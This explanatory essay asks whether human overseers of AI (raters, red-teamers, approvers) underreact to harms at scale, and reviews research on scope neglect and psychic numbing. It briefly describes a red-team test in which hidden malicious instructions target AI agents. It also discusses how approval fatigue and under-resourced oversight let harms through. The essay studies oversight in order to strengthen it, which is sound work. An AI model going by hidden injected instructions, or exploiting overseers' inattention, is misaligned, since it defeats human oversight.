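# Do human overseers systematically underreact to harms at AI scale?

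## What overseers judge, and what counts as underreacting

Human overseers of artificial intelligence (AI) check what AI systems produce or do and step in when they expect harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring a system and intervening in it, and measures its success by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and AI developers rely on oversight at several stages, from training a model to deciding whether to release it.

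Overseers have to judge harms whose scale is hard to grasp. A popular chatbot gives so many answers that a fault can hurt thousands of people even if it is so rare that any one user is unlikely to encounter it. Developers also try to guard against events that will probably never happen but would kill very many people. Psychologists have found in a number of experiments that concern for victims grows more slowly than the number of victims, and sometimes hardly grows at all. If overseers respond in the same way, they will underreact most to the largest harms. The worry is about systematic error, which runs in the same direction across people and cases. Overseers who are sometimes too lax and sometimes too strict also make mistakes, but those partly cancel.

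### Who the overseers are and what they see

An overseer here is anyone whose judgment is used to catch harm from an AI system. Overseers work in at least three kinds of job and look at very different things in each.

A rater scores or compares a model's answers, and developers use these judgments to train or evaluate the model. The rater sees one answer, or two to choose between, and typically isn't shown how often the model gives answers of that kind.

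A red-teamer tries to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses, and so sees a set of attempts, some of which may work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, commissioned one such test from Trajectory Labs. The testers wrote 72 scenarios in which an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) comes across malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, and ran each ten times. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models with an automatic safety check switched on. That is a good result, but weaker evidence than it looks. Even if one treats the attempts as independent, which overstates the evidence, it rules out only success rates above about 1 in 240 (at 95 per cent confidence).

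An approver permits or blocks a single action or a whole release. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, long asked users by default to approve each command and file change, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users faced dozens or hundreds of these requests a day and approved 97 per cent of them. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for individual and team subscribers, so many of these decisions no longer reach a person.

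Approving a release happens less often but matters more, because one decision covers every later use of the model. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes its procedure in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Release approvers rely on test results and other people's reports, usually without having seen the harm themselves.

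Most overseers look at cases one at a time. Seeing a rate requires aggregated data, and Gaube and colleagues assign that task to a separate layer of oversight, in which developers monitor a system's behaviour over days or weeks.

Some scholars use the word "oversight" more narrowly. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person whose approval a process needs in order to run is part of that process and, strictly speaking, does not oversee it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which aims to prevent failures before or during operation, from oversight, which mostly detects and remedies them. They still count red-teaming before release as oversight. These distinctions matter for law and accountability but less for the psychology, since a person inside the process can misjudge a harm just as an outside auditor can.

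### Two ways for a harm to be large

A system's expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over every occasion on which the harm can occur. It can be large because there are many occasions or because the harm is enormous. These two cases look very different to an overseer, as some invented numbers can illustrate.

Suppose that one answer in a million seriously harms one person, and that a system gives two billion answers a day. It then harms 2,000 people a day. A rater who reads 500 answers a day, drawn at random from the system's output, would see a harmful one about once in 2,000 working days, or roughly once in eight years. The chance of seeing none in a given year is about 88 per cent. Over those eight years the system harms nearly six million people, while the rater sees almost only safe answers and records each of them correctly.

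Hiring more raters helps with detection. A thousand raters who together read half a million answers a day would come across a case every two days. But only one rater would see each case, and that rater would see one bad answer rather than 2,000 injured people.

Researchers who study rare failures in language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) start from the same arithmetic. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, take a million queries a day and a harm rate of one in a million, which makes one harmful output a day on average. The average differs from the chance that the harm happens at all. For the latter, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the formula

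$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

where *n* is the number of queries and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that query *i* produces the harmful behaviour. With a million queries at one in a million each, this comes to about 63 per cent. With two billion queries it is so close to certainty that the difference has no practical meaning. The average is the right quantity for harms that add up one person at a time. The chance of at least one matters more where a single failure would be a disaster, for instance if a model gave one capable person working instructions for a weapon.

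Small-scale testing can miss both. Evaluators usually sample only one or a few answers per question, but Angell and colleagues found questions to which models gave a harmful answer only after 10,000 samples or more. A rater who judges a single answer to such a question will nearly always be right to call it safe, but will learn almost nothing about whether the model ever answers that question harmfully.

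The other situation is a single unlikely catastrophe. Suppose a released system has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing an event that kills a million people. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year, but almost every year would have none and a very rare one would have a million. An approver who releases the system has a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing ten quiet years, so the decision will probably seem right whether or not it was.

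Someone with enough data could count the 2,000 daily injuries, but anyone estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened has to rely on argument and indirect evidence. If that estimate is off by a factor of ten, the expected toll is 10 or 1,000 deaths a year instead of 100.

### How concern changes with scale

Scope neglect means valuing a harm or benefit with little regard to how many people or things it affects. In one survey, for example, people offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Psychic numbing means feeling less per victim as the number of victims grows. The two are related, but psychic numbing can occur without scope neglect. Someone can feel no more for a thousand victims than for ten, yet do the multiplication and decide to spend a hundred times as much on the thousand.

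A simple formula makes the comparison exact:

$$V = k \times N^{e}$$

Here *N* is the number of people harmed and *V* is the weight a person gives to the harm, in units such as money, hours of work or days of delay. The constant *k* is the weight given to a single victim. The exponent *e* is the elasticity, the percentage change in *V* for a one per cent change in *N*. When *N* rises a hundredfold, *V* is multiplied by 100 to the power *e*.

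| Elasticity (*e*) | *V* after a hundredfold rise in *N* | Concern per victim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times as large | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 10 times as large | one tenth of what it was |
| 0 | unchanged | one hundredth of what it was |

Suppose an approver would delay a release by one day to prevent 20 injuries. To prevent 2,000 injuries, they would accept a delay of 100 days if their elasticity is 1, ten days if it is 0.5, and one day if it is 0.

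The form of the equation comes from research on the senses, as the psychologist Paul Slovic explains in a 2007 essay that was later put online (Slovic (2023), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*). In some experiments on brightness the exponent is about 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. Slovic proposes that people's response to loss of life may flatten in much the same way.

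Researchers can estimate *e* by asking people to value things of different sizes. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US federal officials for the most each programme could cost and still be worth funding, and varied the programmes' impact up to a thousandfold. Taking logarithms turns the equation into a straight line, log *V* = log *k* + *e* log *N*, whose slope, *e*, is the elasticity.

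Such estimates are informative only if the response scale leaves room for a proportional answer. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, no rating can be more than five times another, however strongly the rater feels. A low elasticity also describes how steeply someone's concern rises with the number of victims, not how high it is. Toma and Bell point out that a flat response can mean too much weight on small effects as well as too little on large ones. For example, a person who gives a single victim ten times the proportional weight and has an elasticity of 0.5 overreacts to every harm with fewer than 100 victims and underreacts to every harm with more.

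### Underreacting compared with what

Calling a reaction too weak requires knowing how strong it should have been. Three benchmarks are plausible, and the same overseer can underreact by one but not by another.

One benchmark is proportional concern. Slovic reasons that if every life has equal value, saving *N* lives is worth *N* times as much as saving one. Toma and Bell also treat an elasticity of 1 as the natural benchmark. This rule is simple and fits the expected-harm calculation, but it is not the only defensible one. Slovic also describes a model in which large losses count more than proportionally because they threaten the survival of a whole community. On that model, a million deaths in one event are worse than a million separate deaths, and an approver who treats the 1-in-10,000 catastrophe as equivalent to 100 ordinary deaths a year is underreacting.

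Another benchmark is the overseer's own considered values, meaning what they would endorse after thinking it through with the facts in view. This allows for people who do not want their response to scale with numbers. Toma and Bell give the example of an official who gains something from launching a new programme, however many people it reaches. Similarly, a rater who understands the numbers may still give the lowest score to any answer that helps plan a murder, whether it could help one murderer or a hundred, because they believe a model should never give such help.

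An experimenter can test whether a flat response reflects what people value by presenting the same facts more clearly. If people change their valuations, their original answers did not directly express their values. This test works well in an experiment but is much harder to apply to a workforce of raters, who may not share the same values.

The third benchmark is the written risk standard of the overseer's organisation. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a harm counts as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set the bar this high so that the worst risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", which is close to a promise of proportional concern. A standard like this is the easiest benchmark to check an approver against, because the company committed to it in advance.

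But an overseer can satisfy a written standard and still fall short on the other benchmarks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has a far lower bar: it includes risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, "arising from a single incident". The million-death catastrophe clearly qualifies. The 2,000 daily injuries from the other example may not, even if many of them are fatal, because each happens in a separate conversation. (The list of covered risks is open-ended, so an approver could still choose to count them.)

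Standards also change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its *Preparedness Framework* after its model Astra came near a critical threshold for cyberattack capability. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet that threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards.

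### Where a reaction can fail

When an overseer lets a serious harm through, the outcome alone does not reveal what went wrong. Slovic describes a chain in which attention makes feeling possible and feeling motivates action, and the chain can break at any link. For AI oversight it helps to separate four failures:

- The overseer does not notice the harm. The rater in the example may go eight years without meeting a harmful answer, or may meet one and skim past it. Manheim and Homewood regard the ability to detect failures as the fundamental requirement of oversight.
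- The overseer notices the harm but misjudges its probability. After ten quiet years a 1-in-10,000 risk can come to seem like no risk, and after a vivid briefing it can seem like 1 in 100.
- The overseer gets the probability right and misjudges the size, treating a million deaths as not much worse than a thousand. Scope neglect and psychic numbing belong here.
- The overseer judges the harm correctly and does nothing effective about it, perhaps for lack of time or authority. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn that an approval prompt or a pause button can give the appearance of supervision to people who lack the means to act on what they find.

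These failures need different remedies. Stating more clearly how many people a command could hurt won't help if the approver has stopped reading the requests, and making approvers more attentive will help little if nobody has the power to stop the release.

Errors can also offset each other. Suppose an approver treats the 1-in-10,000 risk as 1 in 100, and responds to a million deaths as if they were 10,000. The approver still reaches the right answer, 100 expected deaths a year. An overseer can therefore be quite numb to numbers without underreacting overall, so evidence of numbing in experiments does not settle how overseers behave.

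### Four views of the problem

Four views of how people respond to large harms lead to different predictions about overseers, though different views could be true of different jobs. The numbing view is that action depends on feeling, and feeling does not grow in proportion to the size of a harm, so overseers will underreact, most of all to the largest harms. Critics of that view hold that the effect is smaller and less general than commonly believed, which would make it a poor basis for predicting what overseers do. A third view is that people give too much weight to rare, frightening harms because of probability neglect, which means reacting to how bad an outcome would be and ignoring how unlikely it is. The attention view is that people fail to notice harms, so the size of a harm cannot affect their response. This happens either because harms are rare among the items they inspect, or because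 they develop what Anthropic calls approval fatigue and stop looking closely at what they approve.

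## The view that feeling does not keep up with numbers

Slovic begins his case for the numbing view by asking why people who would go to great lengths to rescue one stranger do so little about mass killing. Ignorance does not explain it, because US officials knew about the genocides of the past century. A general lack of compassion does not explain it either, since private donors gave more than $1 billion to the victims of the Asian tsunami of December 2004. Yet in 2004, ABC's nightly news covered the killing in Darfur for a total of 18 minutes, NBC's for five and CBS's for three. Slovic grants that political obstacles hinder intervention, but he thinks such regular neglect may also have a cause in human psychology.

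### How a number gets its weight

Slovic's explanation rests on affect, the feeling (not always conscious) that something is good or bad. Affect arises quickly and without effort, and in his account it gives information its meaning. Someone may understand that 800,000 people died in Rwanda, but if the number arouses no feeling, it will hardly influence what they do. People could correct for this through careful analysis. But Slovic draws on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who suggest that people check their intuitions only loosely and so act on many of them, including some that are mistaken.

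None of this would matter if feeling grew in step with the number of victims. Slovic argues that it did not evolve that way, because early humans needed to react to visible, immediate dangers to themselves and their small group. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, and his case rests instead on evidence that people respond more strongly to individual victims than to totals.

Some of that evidence comes from experiments with real money. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave people leaving a psychology experiment the chance to donate up to $5 of their earnings to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others read figures, such as the 11 million people in Ethiopia who needed food aid, and a third group read both. People who read only about Rokia gave far more than those who read only the figures. Among those who read both, the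 average gift fell to $1.43, which was not reliably more than the $1.14 average among those who read only the figures. Adding the figures therefore reduced donations to a child whose need had not changed, whereas it should have made no difference if statistics merely failed to move people.

Kogut and Ritov asked people to contribute to the treatment of either one sick child or a group of eight. In both cases the treatment cost about $300,000 in total, enough to save the one child or all eight. People still gave far more to the single child, and reported more distress, than they did for the group.

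Västfjäll, Peters and Slovic compared responses to one victim and to two. Swedish students gave less, and felt less positive about giving, when their money would go to either Rokia or a boy called Moussa than when it would go to one named child. But the students in the two-child group did not know which child they would help, and that uncertainty alone may have weakened their feelings. Slovic cites an experiment in which people expected to feel less pleased with a prize when they did not yet know which of two they had won.

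All these experiments compare one victim with several or many. They support the identifiable victim effect, which is people's greater willingness to help one identified person than a group or a statistic. They do not show whether people respond differently to 200,000 victims than to 2,000. An approver reading a risk assessment is more likely to face a comparison between large numbers like these.

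### Birds in oil ponds

The best-known test of large numbers is a survey about birds, reported by Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992). They surveyed shoppers at two malls near Atlanta using contingent valuation, which means asking people what they would pay for something that no market sells. Exxon funded the work after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. The company faced damage claims that might rest on similar surveys, so it stood to gain if such surveys proved unreliable. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass the test and that the result surprised him.

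The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of a questionnaire and collected 1,205 responses. Respondents read that migrating waterfowl died each year after landing in ponds of waste oil, that wire nets over the ponds would prevent this, and that oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. They then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year. The versions differed only in how many birds the nets would save and what share this was of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl. The researchers left out about 29 per cent of the answers, mostly because people gave no figure or entered zero as a protest.

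| Birds saved each year | Share of the region's waterfowl, as described | Mean offer | Median offer | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1 per cent | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | less than 1 per cent | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | about 2 per cent | $88 | $25 | 281 |

Between the smallest and the largest number, the means imply an elasticity of about 0.02, and the medians imply zero. Offers varied widely, so the true difference in means could be larger than the observed $8. But at 95 per cent confidence it is below about $37, which would still be an elasticity of less than 0.1.

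Households could not realistically have made offers in proportion to the number of birds, because one that would pay $80 for 2,000 birds would have had to offer $8,000 a year for 200,000. Desvousges and colleagues used a much easier test, which required only that offers rise with the number of birds, and they found no detectable rise. The percentages are a more serious complication. Someone who skipped the counts and read only the percentages saw three small numbers, and might reasonably have decided that the bird population was safe in every case.

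In a companion survey, people offered no more to limit the damage from all oil spills than to limit the damage from small ones alone. Their answers also depended heavily on the form of the question. When people could name any sum, 3 per cent offered $1,000 or more, but 34 per cent said yes when asked whether they would pay $1,000. They probably had no settled value to report, so their failure to offer more for all spills is less surprising and is weaker evidence of what they felt.

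Desvousges and colleagues did not claim to know the cause. Kahneman and colleagues proposed one in 1999, which Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) quotes in an essay on cognitive biases and global risks. They suggest that the story makes readers picture a typical incident, perhaps an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and that the feeling this image arouses largely determines how much they would pay. The image contains one bird whether 2,000 die or 200,000. When the numbers do have some influence, Kahneman and colleagues think that size adds a little to this feeling when it ought to multiply it. Yudkowsky gives an example from a study by Carson and Mitchell, who raised the stated risk of death from chlorinated drinking water by a factor of 600. The amount people would pay rose from $3.78 to $15.23, an elasticity of about 0.2.

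Yudkowsky lists two other explanations for flat offers. People may be buying a feeling of moral satisfaction, which costs them about the same whatever the cause. Or they may have a fixed sum in mind for "the environment" and offer it in reply to any environmental question. The bird study's results fit all three explanations, but which one is right matters for AI oversight. If people were drawing on a fixed budget for good causes, their offers reveal little about how bad they thought the deaths were. An overseer who scores an answer or blocks a release is not drawing on such a budget.

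### The same number of lives in a larger crowd

*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) reports three studies on saving people. The first two kept the number of lives saved constant and varied how many people were at risk. If concern grows more slowly as deaths rise, people should value saving the same number of lives less when the toll is larger. If the elasticity of concern with respect to deaths were 0.5, people would value cutting a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 about eight times as much as cutting one from 99,000 to 98,000.

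In the first study, 54 students imagined that they were officials of a small developing country and compared government programmes in pairs. Two of the programmes would provide clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera. Each would save 4,500 lives, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with a plan to improve roads and a plan to create jobs, but never with each other. On a scale from −6 to +6, where positive numbers favoured the refugees, the small-camp programme averaged 0.45 and the large-camp programme −0.20, a modest but statistically reliable difference. When asked directly, 44 per cent of the students said it was better to save the lives in the smaller camp and 42 per cent had no preference. Even those with no preference had favoured the small camp in the paired comparisons, although that result just missed the usual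 threshold for significance.

The second study found a much larger effect. In it, 162 students judged whether a small country should send a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for camps of 11,000 people and 4.54 for camps of 250,000. They would send the plane to small camps 93 per cent of the time and to large ones 59 per cent of the time. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues excluded from this analysis the 17 per cent of students who mistakenly thought the plane would save more lives in a small camp.

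Students marked down large camps just as much when the camps had plenty of water as when they had very little. Scarce water might start a riot in a crowd of 250,000, or the people it saved might soon catch the disease again. Either could be a sensible reason to avoid the large camps, but then students should have marked them down most when they had very little water.

The same study's finding about probability is at least as relevant to AI risk. In half of the scenarios, the plane's equipment had only a 60 per cent chance of working. This cut the expected number of lives saved by 40 per cent but lowered the average rating only from 5.67 to 5.33. Camp size, which made no difference to the number of lives saved, changed the rating more than five times as much.

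In the third study, 165 students each played the head of a medical foundation and stated how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. They did this for three diseases, which killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. As the death toll rose, 65 per cent of the students asked for more lives, with medians of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Someone who gave those median answers would fund a treatment that saves 10,000 people from the least deadly disease but reject one that saves 50,000 from the deadliest. Another 28 per cent gave the same number for all three diseases, with a median of 100 lives.

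The students then ranked three treatments after reading how many lives each would save. One would save 10,000 people, or 67 per cent of those who would otherwise die. The others would save 15,000 (9 per cent) and 20,000 (7 per cent). This time 60 per cent of the students ranked the treatments strictly by the number of lives saved, and 16 per cent strictly by the percentage. Numbness to large numbers alone does not easily explain why students who had mostly been swayed by the size of the disease now mostly ranked by lives saved.

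### Why shares are easier to judge than counts

A simpler explanation fits most of these results. In each study, the share of people saved fell as the group at risk grew, and people may judge by the share because they find it easier. *Scope Insensitivity* (Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2015), a paper on how public policy values lives, illustrates this with a programme that saves 80 per cent of the people at risk. Such a programme is clearly good, but it is hard to judge whether saving 80 people is good without knowing how many were in danger or what another programme could do.

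Slovic found the same thing when different groups of students rated their support for an airport-safety measure from 0 to 20. Yudkowsky reports that a measure that would save 150 lives scored 10.4 on average, while one that would save 98 per cent of 150 lives scored 13.6. Slovic suggests that the second measure scored higher, despite saving fewer people, because 98 per cent is so close to 100 per cent.

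Dickert and colleagues then looked at whether people endorse the rule their choices follow. They asked 41 people to divide up to €5,000 among the hungry in a village of 100, and showed them three plans. In the first, aid rose by the same amount for each additional person in need. In the second, it rose more and more slowly, and in the third, it fell as the number in need grew. Participants clearly preferred the first plan, and nobody chose the third. But when the same people chose between two food projects, about two thirds of those who answered preferred one that would save 102 out of 115 people to one that would save 105 out of 247.

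The study is small, and the inconsistent choice saved only three fewer hypothetical lives. Dickert and colleagues accept that favouring a high proportion can make sense when the survival of a whole group is at stake. Still, the study offers the kind of evidence needed to call a choice an error by a person's own standards, because the same people had endorsed proportional aid minutes earlier.

Disaster aid can also seem not to keep up with the number of people affected. Dickert and colleagues compare two disasters from 2010. The earthquake in Haiti affected about 3 million people and drew more than $3 billion in aid, or roughly $1,000 per person. The flood in Pakistan affected about 20 million and drew $2.2 billion, or $110 per person. They warn against reading these amounts directly as the value donors put on a life, since the same money may have bought more aid in Pakistan.

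It is easy to judge AI harms by the share of answers that are harmful rather than by the number of people hurt. One harmful answer in a million is very reassuring to an approver, even when, as in the earlier example, it means 2,000 injured people a day.

### A curve that flattens and a curve that collapses

Slovic proposes two pictures of how concern changes as deaths rise. Both fit the equation *V* = *k* × *N<sup>e</sup>*. In the first, *e* lies between 0 and 1, so concern keeps rising but each further victim adds less than the one before. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call this psychophysical numbing, by analogy with how sensations of light and sound level off. In the second, concern is greatest for a single victim, weakens with the second victim and eventually collapses, when the victims become a statistic. Dickert and colleagues use a negative exponent for this curve. The table shows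 both curves, using illustrative exponents of 0.5 and −0.5 and setting concern for one victim at 1.

| Number of victims | Concern if it flattens | Concern if it collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

If an approver learns that a fault has injured 2,000 users rather than one, the flattening curve predicts only about 45 times as much concern. The collapsing curve predicts less concern than for a single injury, much as the famine statistics reduced donations to Rokia. A company would put totals at the top of its incident reports if it believed the first curve, but would worry about doing so if it believed the second.

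Both curves also imply that the way a company groups its reports affects how much total concern they produce. On the flattening curve, if a single injury produces one unit of concern, one report of 2,000 injuries produces 45 units, while 20 reports of 100 injuries each produce 200 units in total. That assumes the reader reacts to each report as strongly as to the first, which is doubtful for anyone who reads such reports all day.

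The evidence for the flattening curve is broader than the evidence for a collapse. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite work by Summers, Slovic and others that found an exponent of 0.32 for how large people judge the death tolls of wars to be. In the drinking-water study, the response also rose slowly. The bird study found an elasticity near zero, which is on the border between the two curves. Slovic's evidence for a collapse comes from groups of two and eight and from the contrast between Rokia and the famine statistics, and he says only that this curve "might" follow. No result described so far shows concern falling as the number of victims rises from, say, 1,000 to 100,000.

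### Three explanations, and an experiment to separate two of them

One explanation for numbing is that people have a limited capacity for feeling. In Yudkowsky's version, the brain cannot release enough neurotransmitters to feel a thousand times the grief of one funeral. Such a limit explains why concern would level off as the number of victims grows, but not why it would fall. To explain a fall, Slovic adds that people see an individual as a coherent whole and think about one person more fully than about a group.

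A second explanation is that people find a bare number hard to evaluate, as with the airport measure. This best explains the cases in which presenting the numbers differently restored sensitivity. The students in the foundation study mostly ranked treatments by lives saved once they could compare the totals. In the research on wars, the exponent rose from 0.32 to 0.99 when people saw the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, though their capacity for feeling had not changed. But these were judgments and rankings, which people can make without feeling much, so their capacity for feeling may also be limited.

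Cameron and Payne (2011) proposed a third explanation, that people hold back feelings they expect to be a burden. People expect eight suffering children to require more money and cause them more distress than one, so they have more reason to keep themselves from caring. If this is right, compassion should drop for larger groups only when people expect to be asked for help. If people instead have a limited capacity for feeling, expecting a request should make no difference.

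*Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 120 people read about either one child or eight children from Darfur. Half knew they would later state how much they would donate, and the other half expected only to rate their feelings. Those who expected the donation question felt more compassion for one child than for eight, while the others felt more compassion for the eight.

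The design is a good one, but the result rests on about 30 people per group, and it did not reappear when Hagman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,177. Compassion was then higher for eight children whether or not people expected the donation question, which is awkward for both explanations because there was no collapse left to explain. The manipulation was also weak, since more than half of the people who had heard nothing about donating expected the question anyway. (Slovic is a co-author of this replication, so one of the people testing the rival theory was the leading advocate of limited capacity.)

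An approver who takes a large harm seriously may have to delay a launch and argue with colleagues. This gives the approver a motive to suppress the feeling, and the motive is strongest for the worst harms. A rater who gives an answer a low score faces neither consequence. If suppression causes the numbness, approvers with a stake in the release should be more numb than outside reviewers who read the same report, whereas limited capacity should leave both groups equally numb.

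### How the argument reaches AI

Yudkowsky's essay extends the argument from donations to global catastrophes. He argues that when a possible toll rises from 10 million deaths to 100 million, people's determination to prevent it does not grow tenfold, and that the increase is only "one more zero on paper for our eyes to glaze over".

Yudkowsky also suspects that people switch to a different kind of thinking when a harm is larger than any disaster in recorded history, a change that neither of Slovic's curves describes. People who would never hurt a child, he writes, hear about human extinction and say that perhaps the species doesn't deserve to survive. He calls this an anecdotal observation and notes that there was no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks at the time.

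In experiments by Finucane and colleagues, people who learned that a technology had large benefits also judged it less risky, although the information had no bearing on risk. Yudkowsky recalls that he once expected AI to bring the largest benefits of any technology and felt "not the least anxiety" about it. An approver who is excited about a new model could make the same mistake. This error of feeling can lower the perceived probability of a harm as well as its perceived size, and a better sense of large numbers would not correct it.

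The argument applies to AI developers only if they judge danger by intuition, as they must when they have no reliable technical method for judging how dangerous a system is. Because intuition responds poorly to orders of magnitude, they will misjudge some risks. They can worry too much about small risks as well as too little about large ones, so the argument predicts underreaction only if the risks in question are larger than those their level of concern suits.

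Yudkowsky warns against using such findings to attack opponents in debate. A critic should show which facts others got wrong before accusing them of bias. An approver's numbness to large numbers is not evidence that a given model is dangerous.

The route from the experiments to AI overseers has several steps, and many of them are assumptions.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| People who judge one harm at a time respond weakly to its size. | The bird study and the refugee-camp studies support this, though some later replications of numbing effects have failed. |
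| They do so because feeling guides their judgment and does not grow with the number. | Partly supported. The difficulty of evaluating numbers explains several of the same results. |
| What people would pay or donate shows how bad they think a harm is. | Assumption. |
| People respond to possible future victims of an AI system as they do to victims who already need help. | Assumption. |
| Trained overseers with written rules respond like students and shoppers. | Assumption. The federal officials whom Toma and Bell surveyed are a closer comparison. |
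| Overseers know how many people a harm affects. | Often true of approvers, but not of raters who see one answer at a time. |
| The numbness of individuals carries over into what an organisation decides. | Assumption. |

The assumption about money could lead to underestimating or overestimating how strongly overseers respond to larger harms. Overseers don't pay for safety out of their own pockets, so a limited household budget can't keep their responses from growing with the harm, and they may be more sensitive to its size than the Atlanta shoppers. But many raters use a rating scale too short to express a proportional response, even if they feel one.

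Organisations can also replace intuition with procedure. Dickert and colleagues suggest cost-benefit analysis, or a threshold that triggers action automatically once a certain number of lives is at risk. They leave the question of how far experts can protect themselves against intuitive valuations to future research. Higher stakes alone may not protect them. Yudkowsky writes that studies commonly find that incentives do not remove such biases, and cites an experiment in China in which Kachelmeier and Shehata offered people the equivalent of three months' salary. He argues that people make these mistakes because they do not know how to do better, and that knowing lives depend on the answer does not teach them how.

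## The view that the numbing effect is weaker than claimed

Several of the best-known experiments on numbing used small samples. When other researchers repeated them with hundreds or thousands of people, they often found no effect and sometimes found the opposite. Critics conclude that psychologists overstated the effect. Some economists also argue that survey answers that barely change with the size of a harm reflect badly designed questions and limited household budgets more than weak concern.

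How much a failed replication should ease the worry about overseers depends on which effect failed to replicate. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* that researchers tend to conflate several effects. The three that matter here are scope neglect, the identifiable victim effect and proportion dominance, which is a preference for saving a larger share of those at risk even when the number saved is the same. A person can show any of these without the others. Scope neglect matters most for AI oversight, because many overseers never see an identified victim.

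### One child, eight children and millions

Maier, Wong and Feldman ran a new version of the experiment with Rokia, the girl from Mali. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists the new version as a failure. The researchers measured the effect of identifying the victim with partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation in people's answers that one factor explains, after setting aside what the other factors explain. They estimated it at .000, with a 95 per cent interval that ends at .003, so identifying the victim explained at most about 0.3 per cent of that variation.

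Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) suggest in *The elusive power of the individual victim* why the original result may have been misleading. One group saw a picture of Rokia, a child, read her story and learned how their money would help her. The other group read bullet points of statistics about whole populations, including adults, with no picture and no explanation of what a donation would do. Any of these differences could have increased donations to Rokia.

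Hart and colleagues wrote two nearly identical appeals, one about Rokia and the other about girls across Kenya, to remove other differences between them. They showed each with a photograph, a map or no image. Among 1,085 Americans, they found no reliable difference in feelings, donations, willingness to volunteer or support for government aid. In another study, with 924 people, they compared appeals about one poor single mother, five such mothers, millions of them, and one mother alongside the millions. The number again made no reliable difference. Neither study exactly repeated the original study, because participants pledged part of a $50 prize they might win, whereas the original donors gave up money they had already earned.

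Majumder and colleagues kept closer to the original when they repeated Kogut and Ritov's comparison of one sick child with eight. They used the same pictures but recruited 2,003 Americans, compared with 112 students in the original study. Kogut and Ritov had found that identifying the victim raised contributions more for a single child than for a group. Majumder and colleagues found no such pattern, and average offers were about $3 for both one child and eight. They capped offers at $5, and about 36 per cent of people in one condition offered the full amount, so the cap may have hidden some differences.

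Older studies of identified victims also show a weak effect when pooled. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of .05 between identifying a victim and helping. That correlation explains 0.25% of the variation in helping. The three studies with the most statistical power found almost no effect; in one of them, with 12,802 participants, the correlation was .004.

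Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same data to allow for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and leave out null ones, and the estimated effect fell to .002. By their calculation, the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

The reanalysis is easier to dispute than the new experiments. It used robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which averages the results of many statistical models and by default gives half the starting weight to models with an effect of exactly zero. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a blog post about the method in general, explains how the method can shrink a real effect. In its example, a true effect of 0.20 falls to 0.10 because the method assumes in advance that small effects are more likely than large ones, then to 0.05 when the method averages in the zero-effect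 models. This is a good reason not to take the .002 figure too literally, but it does not weaken the study of 12,802 people or the new replications, which need no correction for missing studies.

Some experiments still find that people give less help to larger groups. In *The effects of embodying wildlife in virtual reality on conservation behaviors*, people donated an average of $2.90 after a message showing one endangered sea turtle and $1.86 after one showing seven. But only about 60 people took part, and the researchers compared the groups on six measures. The difference in donations would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for six comparisons.

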